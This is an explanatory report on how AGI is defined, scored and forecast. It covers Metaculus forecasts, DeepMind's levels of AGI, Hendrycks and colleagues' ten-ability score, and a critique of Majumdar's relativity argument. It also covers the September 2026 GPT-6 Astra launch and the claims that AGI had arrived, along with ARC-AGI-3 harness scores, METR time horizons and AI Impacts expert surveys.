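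These explanations do not fit the strict question as well. It doesn't include a Loebner medal or an Atari game, yet its median moved from April 2030 to October 2033 in eight months of 2025. Users had placed a quarter of their probability before October 2026, which was still a year away, so the passage of time without AGI probably accounts for only about a year of the shift. Some of the rest may come from the roughly 300 forecasters who joined in those months. Opinions probably changed too, about AI in general or robots in particular. Forecasters also considered outside events. In the list of factors on the question's page in March 2026, a Chinese war with Taiwan had 84 votes and strong American regulation had 52.

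If forecasters did come to doubt that AI would keep improving quickly, they were probably wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that most groups had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

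Both medians moved earlier again after June 2026, the weak one by more than nine months and the strict one by more than two years. The passage of time cannot explain this, because it pushes a median later. In early December, the strict median on Metaculus was within two weeks of where it had been in February 2025. Someone who checked only at those two times would have seen a steady forecast, with the expected wait shrinking from about 62 months to 40.

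### From weak AGI to superintelligence

Another Metaculus question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and AI far more capable than people. The median was 42.2 months in November 2024, 29.9 in mid-2025 and 32.8 in October 2025. By the second half of 2026, the median among 357 forecasters was 28.1 months, with the middle half of the probability between about 8 and 117 months. In mid-2025, forecasters also gave a 12% chance to an interval of more than 50 years.

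In February 2025, a related Metaculus question about a "superintelligent oracle" had a shorter median, 19.1 months. The term usually means a system that only answers questions.

To give an interval, a forecaster has to assume that both events have dates and that weak AGI comes first. The second assumption is less safe when weak AGI is defined by a list of tests than when it is a stage that every system passes through. For example, developers might ignore Montezuma's Revenge until 2031, by which time their systems have surpassed human scientists. If someone then ran the game test and one of these systems passed, the interval would be close to zero, or negative if people already regarded the systems as superintelligent. It would not measure how fast AI had improved. The forecasting scale starts at 0.033 months, or about one day, so it hardly allows for this case.

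Adding 28.1 months to the weak median of September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the strict question's median of November 2030 for the first general AI. This is not a strict contradiction, because medians do not add exactly and different people answered each question. With long delays more likely than short ones, the true median for superintelligence would probably be later than the simple sum. The order also makes some sense given the tests, since forecasters may well think that an AI could surpass people at science before any AI can assemble a model Ferrari, as the strict question requires.

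## Scoring AI against human abilities

A Metaculus question about AGI stays open until a single system has passed every test the question lists. Some researchers grade AI systems instead of asking whether AGI has arrived. A team at Google DeepMind sorts systems into levels, and a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, gives each one a percentage score.

### DeepMind's levels

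Engineers and regulators describe self-driving cars by their level of automation. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed similar levels for AGI. Its grid classifies systems by performance, which is how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks they do that well. A "general" system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table shows where the paper placed the systems of 2023.

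| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 (images) | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
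| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None |

Level 0 covers software without AI. Version 5 of the paper renames Level 4 "Exceptional". The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so its English essays are compared with those of people who are literate and fluent in English.

A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the best chatbots wrote short essays and simple programs at the Competent level, but their mathematics and factual accuracy were still at the Emerging level. Morris and colleagues therefore called them "Emerging AGI". They thought Level 2 came closest to many earlier ideas of AGI, while OpenAI's charter fitted Level 4 better, so two people waiting for AGI may have different levels in mind.

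The levels replace one arrival date with five, and each level has a vague boundary. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must master. Their definition requires "most" tasks, but in a footnote they expect the required share to be very high. They think it will probably be below 100%, since people are inconsistent too. A system that is Competent at 60% of tasks would satisfy "most" but fall short of the share they expect.

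They also suggested that Level 2 might bring rapid social change. One reason for doubt is that DeepMind's levels rate only what a system could do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) says that a technology that transforms society must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions.

DeepMind's later work replaces the overall level with a profile of ten separate scores, which are not added up. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides thinking into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary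 school. A system's score on each faculty would be the share of those people it outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues single out two profiles. A system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings, and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Most people would not meet even the lower standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on every one. The true share is larger because human abilities tend to be correlated.

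The paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Good tests do not yet exist for several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) published scores for real systems. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated person. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed over decades by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the theory, is among the paper's 33 authors.

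The scheme has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
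| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's capability profile is uneven, or "jagged", as researchers often call it. The model scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. In the storage tests it has to recall, for example, what was on a shopping list that the user mentioned earlier, or how a story from the day before ended. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the weakness to amnesia, because the user has to explain everything again in each new conversation.

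Developers can partly hide this weakness by giving a model a large context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so that it can reread a whole project every time it gets a question. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that rereading is inefficient and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including its built-in tools. A chatbot that saves notes about its users might therefore do well on memory in DeepMind's scheme, while Hendrycks and colleagues might see the notes as another contortion. The imagined office system that its maker retrains every month raised the same question of what counts as part of a system.

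The paper's scores date from October 2025, and the newest model it covers is GPT-5. A 2026 model would very probably do better on some abilities. For example, GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI puzzles suggest a higher score for on-the-spot reasoning. But GPT-5 already had 7 of 10 points there, so a perfect score would add only 3 to its total. Of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked, 39 were in memory, vision, hearing and speed.

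Anyone can grade a newer model, because the scheme describes tasks rather than relying on a fixed set of questions. The scheme has no official judge, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different totals. They explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested ability, which is a higher standard than the definition suggests, because many people with a university degree have not done so.

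Hendrycks and colleagues add that their score does not directly predict automation. They list other kinds of AI that might arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can engineer a pandemic, automate all AI research or make human labour obsolete.

### How the rule for combining abilities sets the date

Suppose an AI system has five abilities with scores of 90, 80, 60, 40 and 10 out of 100. The first four gain 10 points a year and the last gains 5, until each reaches 100. Everyone agrees on these numbers, but not on which combination of scores amounts to AGI.

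| Rule for AGI | Year in which the system meets it |
|---|---|
| Most of the abilities are at 50 or more | 0 |
| The average is above 80 | 4 |
| Every ability is at 50 or more | 8 |
| Every ability is at 100 | 18 |

In year 4 the scores are 100, 100, 100, 80 and 30, which average 82. The weakest ability takes eight years to rise from 10 to 50 and another ten to reach 100. No score jumps in any year, and the four dates span 18 years only because the rules differ. If the five abilities had risen evenly, it would not have mattered whether a rule used the average score or the lowest.

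Hendrycks and colleagues use the average for their total, although they also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the combined score is

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

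With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity, only the lowest score matters. In the five-ability example, the geometric mean passes 80 in year 6, two years after the ordinary average.

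Fourati applied these rules to the published profiles, using a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%. GPT-5's score fell to 16% with the geometric mean and to 0% with the harmonic mean. Fourati prefers averaging the results across all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The objection to the ordinary average is a good one, but the geometric mean is too sensitive to scores near zero. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's 16% depends on that number. If GPT-5's zero for memory storage were replaced with 1% instead, its geometric mean would be about 39%. Fourati also considers a future model that scores 30% on memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its ordinary average would be three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. Someone who followed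 only the geometric mean might report a breakthrough in general intelligence when one ability had improved from zero to a still poor 30%.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes a system's worst result in each family of tests, such as reasoning or memory, and requires a minimum in every family instead of averaging across abilities. This is close to the rule that gives year 8 in the example.

The score depends on the weights as well as the type of average. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites a list of 16 broad abilities from the literature behind the theory, and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. The list treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count two. If they had combined the two and averaged the marks, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

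Other researchers have used the same theory but chosen very different weights. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) keeps only five areas of ability and gives half the total weight to sensing and movement. On that scale, a program with perfect reasoning and no body would score 50%.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept most of this criticism. They write that they chose equal weights to reward breadth, that many other choices would be reasonable, and that the total could mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would still have amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. This is sound advice for understanding a system, but dating the arrival of AGI still requires a rule that turns the profile into a yes or no.

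The choice of weights eventually stops mattering, though. In the five-ability example, someone who counts only the strongest ability would say the system passed 80 at the start. By year 14 even the weakest ability has reached 80, so every weighted average is at least 80.

Real forecasters do not know how fast each ability will improve. Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement over AGI dates, since people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data. An agreed scoring rule would remove only the part of the disagreement that comes from definitions.

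### Tests made for people

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities tend to go together. Someone with a large vocabulary usually reasons fairly well too. That link may be missing in a machine. A model can have an enormous vocabulary from its training text and still have no memory of last week's conversation. Its training text may also have included the test questions and answers. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers must check whether traditional psychological tests suit computers before using them.

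Hendrycks and colleagues test many narrow abilities separately, so that a strength in one is less likely to cover for a weakness in another. To catch memorised answers, they advise evaluators to reword the questions or use similar new ones. Burnell and colleagues want private questions, several formats for each faculty and an independent audit of both the tests and the results. The audit is important because Google DeepMind builds the kind of system the tests would grade. Aguilera Briones argues more generally that a company's definition may be correct but is less suitable as a public standard when the company has a stake in the verdict.

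These measures should deal with most memorised answers, but they are less useful for deciding whether a high score means the same thing in a machine as in a person. A person who can repeat a long list of digits backwards has a capacity that also helps with following an argument, while a program can reverse the list with one line of code. Tools cause a related problem, because a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving the human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fair, but the quiz still doesn't test memory.

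They also accept that some human faculties may be irrelevant to AI, that AI may have abilities humans lack, and that researchers still have to show how scores on the ten faculties relate to performance at real work. If the relation turns out to be close, the objection will be much weaker.

### "The Relativity of AGI"

Both schemes depend on somebody's choice of tasks. Morris and colleagues respond that an AGI test should be a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, and that a system should lose its claim to a level if people can find several ordinary human tasks it cannot do. Majumdar (2026) goes further in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that AGI has no absolute meaning because generality always depends on a choice of tasks, and that forecasts that do not specify the tasks are "category errors".

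The argument starts from a formal definition, under which whether an agent is AGI depends on a family of tasks, a probability distribution for how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of computing power, time and other resources. The agent must meet nine conditions, including the ability to learn new tasks and to judge its own chances of success. The breadth condition requires the agent to reach a set score on a randomly drawn task with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate, for example 5%.

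Majumdar then offers a proof that an agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof compares a distribution containing only one task, which the agent does well, with one containing only a task it does badly. This shows that a verdict on breadth can depend on the distribution. But nobody would test general intelligence with a single task, so the proof leaves open whether two sensible distributions would ever lead to different verdicts.

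In the next theorem, on fragility, Majumdar states that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into a non-AGI. But the proof works only if the change is larger than δ, the tolerated failure rate. If δ is 5% and an agent passes every task it currently meets, changing 1% of its tasks to ones it cannot do leaves it passing 99%, above the required 95%. Only an agent already close to the limit can lose its status through a tiny change, as with any threshold.

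A theorem against universal robustness contains an error. It is meant to show that an agent fails the robustness condition if some disturbance lowers its performance on any positive share of tasks, but the proof relies on the inequality 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which is false whenever δ is greater than zero. For example, with a tolerance of 5%, an agent that does worse on 1% of tasks still satisfies the condition.

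For a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest expected score across all distributions of those tasks equals its score on its worst task. An agent that reaches the threshold on every task therefore reaches it under every distribution, as happened in year 14 of the five-ability example, when the weights stopped mattering. Majumdar infers from the same result that no standard can be independent of the distribution, but requiring the threshold on every task is such a standard.

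The last major argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1950s result in computer science. It states that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Majumdar concludes that no procedure can certify AGI and that an AI system cannot certify itself. However, Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's definition admits only agents that stay within a fixed budget. If the list of tasks is finite, a tester can in principle run such an agent on all of them. If it is infinite, perfect certification might still be impossible, but a tester could estimate the failure rate from a sample. For example, an agent that fails 10% of tasks will fail about 100 in a sample of 1,000, and an agent with a 5% failure rate is very unlikely to fail that many.

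The argument does show that anyone who announces or predicts AGI should say which tasks they mean. The Metaculus questions already do this, and Hendrycks and colleagues do it in more detail. Majumdar's framework also allows a forecaster to name a range of reasonable task lists instead of one. On Kit Fine's approach to vague words, the claim that AGI exists would then be neither definitely true nor definitely false only in the years when AI counted as AGI on some of those lists but not on others.

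## GPT-6 Astra and the declaration of an AGI era, September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had arrived. He did not say which tasks or tests he had in mind. He closed a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", which is probably the closest thing so far to an announcement that AGI has arrived.

### What Brockman, Altman and Huang said

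Brockman hedged in the briefing. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and says it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect (OpenAI and Microsoft had dropped their AGI clause in April) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He expected that in a couple of years people would ask when AGI had been created. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026).

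Brockman stated his own opinion more plainly in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), recorded before the launch: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

His main reason was that Astra can operate a computer much as a person does, filling out forms and working through spreadsheets on the screen. Until then, he said, progress had to wait for people to write "connectors", the code that links an AI agent to each piece of software. Fortune (2026) points out that in 2024 Anthropic had already offered an agent that could use a computer, so Astra's advance was in how well it did this.

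OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results and did not mention AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

The most direct claim came from outside OpenAI. On 6 September Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. According to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), Huang had declared AGI twice before. In March he had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a test he did not mention in September.

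The AGI Society observed that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence with his statement. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) links Brockman's remarks to "generally smarter than humans", a phrase OpenAI has used elsewhere. In comments to Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans the phrase meant and what AI was smarter at.

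### Two scores on one test

The most striking evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. For each level, it recorded the median number of actions taken by the people who finished.

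ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and manages what it remembers. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. There, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write between one request and the next. The second harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning across requests and compresses long histories. With it, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result with the standard harness.

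Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol had used the standard harness, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement for OpenAI, but a smaller one for the field, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had already scored 30.2%.

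### A model or a system

The standard harness puts Astra in roughly the position of someone who is learning an unfamiliar board game over a week but wakes each morning with no memory of it, only a page of her own notes. If she plays worse than someone who remembers the previous days, her reasoning may still be just as good. The people in ARC Prize's study kept their memories between moves, so the second harness is arguably the fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, where the model has to decide for itself what is worth keeping.

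Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building AI agents, reported that its harness raised the score of an older model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%. Anyone who takes Astra's near-perfect score as proof of AGI should probably also count Opus 5 with that harness as AGI.

How much credit the model deserves depends on what the harness does. A harness that only stores the model's thoughts leaves the thinking to the model, but one that contained strategies for these games would add the intelligence of its engineers. OpenAI states that its settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and any developer can use them, so the assembled system is the right thing for an employer to judge when deciding whether to use Astra. Brockman's suggestion that AGI might date from "this model" concerns the model alone, and the standard score is more direct evidence for or against it.

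The AGI Society also cautions against crediting Astra with abilities that OpenAI has demonstrated only across several systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra had found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it.

### Results on other tests and on office work

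The society assessed Astra against a long list of proposed tests for general intelligence. For two of the oldest, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers cannot account for. Some other abilities on the list had not been tested in Astra at all, and these gaps left the evidence more limited than the number of published benchmarks suggests.

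The scores below come from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, except those in the ARC-AGI-3 row, which were measured with the standard harness for both models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 53.6% | 59.3% |
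| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% |

Astra was nearly perfect at mathematics but failed more than half of the professional tasks in AutomationBench, though it did more than twice as well there as Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch results. The Next Web reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra did worse than Sol on a set of tasks weighted by economic importance.

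Independent groups that combine many tests into one number disagreed about whether Astra was the best model available. Artificial Analysis gave it 61, level with Sol and about five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The research organisation Epoch AI put Astra first, with 166 against 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 was still ahead at programming. ARC Prize saw "a noticeable step-function change" in Astra, and Astra's results on ARC Prize's own test did show one, but neither overall index shows such a large jump.

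Epoch AI later gave some of its own staff's work to six models, including Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch is a single employer with unusual work, but the exercise resembles Ben Mann's hiring test more closely than any benchmark does.

### How reliable a worker has to be

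METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, times human experts on software tasks and estimates the task length, in human time, at which a model would succeed at a given rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* plots this "time horizon" for success rates of 50% and 80%.

The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. In 2025, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability but only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). That is a factor of about five and a half, or roughly two and a half doublings. If both horizons double every four months, models reach any given task length at 80% reliability about ten months after they reach it at 50%. At the 2019 to 2025 pace of slightly less than two doublings a year, the delay is fifteen months or more. If a definition of AGI requires "doing a day's work" but doesn't specify a success rate, the date of AGI's arrival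 is uncertain by about that much. Most employers would want more than 80% reliability, which would make the delay longer.

These estimates have become less precise as models improve, because METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would need for them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

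On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer but lagged on those that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Jobs usually mix both kinds of task, so even a very long time horizon in software is limited evidence that a model could take over a job.

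### The case that AGI is already here

Some people who think AGI exists already thought so before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig said it had arrived in a 2023 essay, and Chen and colleagues made the claim for pre-Astra models in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. Musser explains the reasoning behind the 2023 essay. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, but it cannot do that well without learning grammar and a great deal about the world. The models of 2023 could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine gains a much broader capacity by mastering it.

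People can lose their language to brain damage and still play chess or compose music, but Agüera y Arcas thinks language models have no such separation between language and reasoning. They can also call on other programs where they are weak. The argument is strong if "general" means the opposite of "narrow", since a user can set a chatbot an open-ended range of problems. It would also make Brockman's date at least three years too late.

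A second argument is based on the work the model can do. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that testers with early access ran more than 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) through the model and concluded that it was a fully capable AI engineer for less than $6 an hour. Astra chose and trained models, labelled data, and deployed and debugged whole systems. That is impressive, but it is only one occupation, and AGI as defined in OpenAI's charter must be able to do most economically valuable work.

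Defenders of the claim also complain that critics keep raising the standard. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. One is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. Other tasks on the list are ordinary, such as laughing at the right moments in a film or mastering a new video game within hours.

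### The case against

Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of settling a scientific question "by corporate fiat". This criticism of Huang's post seems right, because the post contained no argument, but it doesn't show whether Astra is AGI.

ARC Prize gave a better reason for doubt. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks, so a system that succeeds at them may still lack something people have, even though failure would show a gap. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* had stated "We do not yet have AGI" and offered its data on human players as the "receipt". The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems, but Astra overtook them within five months. ARC Prize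 still declined to call it AGI, consistent with its warning at the test's launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right. Such failures would rule out AGI under a definition that requires every human ability, but not under OpenAI's charter, which is concerned with economically valuable work, because few employers pay for tasks an eight-year-old can do.

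Johnson argues that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by, and so does not believe it is AGI. But the lack of a stable definition is a reason to leave the question undecided, and it counts as much against a confident "no" as against Huang's "yes". Marcus and Brundage have stronger positions because they at least stated in advance what would change their minds.

### What the declaration changed

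Calling the model AGI had very little practical effect. No regulator certifies AGI. Constantin describes an American pre-release review that was voluntary and did not amount to government approval, and European powers to evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Neither depends on whether anybody calls the model AGI. The possible exception among contracts is Amazon's investment in OpenAI, part of which reportedly could depend on AGI or a stock market listing. Brockman's remarks, which he did not call a formal declaration, would be a weak basis for claiming that money.

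OpenAI did change its release plans because of a different threshold, its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model to receive that rating, which means a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The company had defined the rating in advance, and its staff could act on it without settling whether Astra was generally intelligent.

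On the day of Huang's post, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. He argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, a concern that does not depend on the claim that AGI has arrived.

On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia fell 2%, while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15%. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that companies closely tied to OpenAI were rising because Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead. Investors would have had that reason to buy regardless of what Brockman called the model.

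The economist Basil Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so lenders can demand higher rates. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates, so a world growing at 10% a year would have real rates near 10%. Real rates barely moved in response to Astra. He also cites Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields had fallen by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points around major model releases. This is good evidence that investors did not suddenly expect explosive growth, but it cannot show whether they were right or whether a system could be AGI without causing such growth.

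### An arrival named in retrospect

Brockman left the dating of AGI to people looking back from a few years later. This is less evasive than it sounds, because an event can be real and have a date even if people recognise its importance only afterwards. When rebels in Prague threw two of the emperor's governors out of a castle window in May 1618, nobody there could have known that the Thirty Years' War had begun, but historians now say with confidence that it had.

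Historians can date that war because the later fighting grew out of the revolt in Prague. To date AGI to Astra in the same way, they would have to trace large changes to this model rather than to the ones before or after it. That may be difficult, because other companies had models of similar strength in September and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. Siegler doubts there will be a single moment when everything changed.

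If he is right, later writers will have to choose among several releases based on what they mean by AGI. September 2026 might then be a convenient marker for a gradual change, much as textbooks pick a year for the start of the Industrial Revolution. Brockman's word "era" suits a gradual change better than "arrival" does. But such a date would not help anyone who has to act when AGI arrives, such as a regulator or the parties to a contract, because they would learn it years too late.

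## Expert surveys whose dates lie decades apart

Four months before Greg Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived, the median expert on a large forecasting panel predicted it would arrive in 2050. Claims about what "experts" expect usually come from surveys like this one, and the dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the best-known case, two questions with almost the same meaning drew answers 69 years apart.

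### One survey, two dates

In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. It was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. AI Impacts asked respondents in two ways when machines would outperform people at everything (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

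The larger group, 1,714 people, answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined answers gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The smaller group, 774 people, dated the full automation of labour, when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do each one without help, better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave it a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

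An occupation consists largely of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in every occupation, including surgery. Anyone who accepts this should think full automation at least as likely as HLMI by any given year and so date it no later, but the researchers dated it 69 years later.

The implication is not quite certain, because a job may be more than the sum of its tasks. A head nurse also decides which task matters most at a given moment, and machines that each excel at one task might work together badly. But setting priorities and coordinating others are tasks too, so it is hard to see why the step from tasks to whole jobs would take decades.

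The earlier surveys show the same gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents to the first survey put full automation 122 years away.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Sarma and colleagues make the gap look less strange than it is by describing HLMI as the ability to carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical person. The survey's standard is much harder because it covers every task.

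### Why the answers differ

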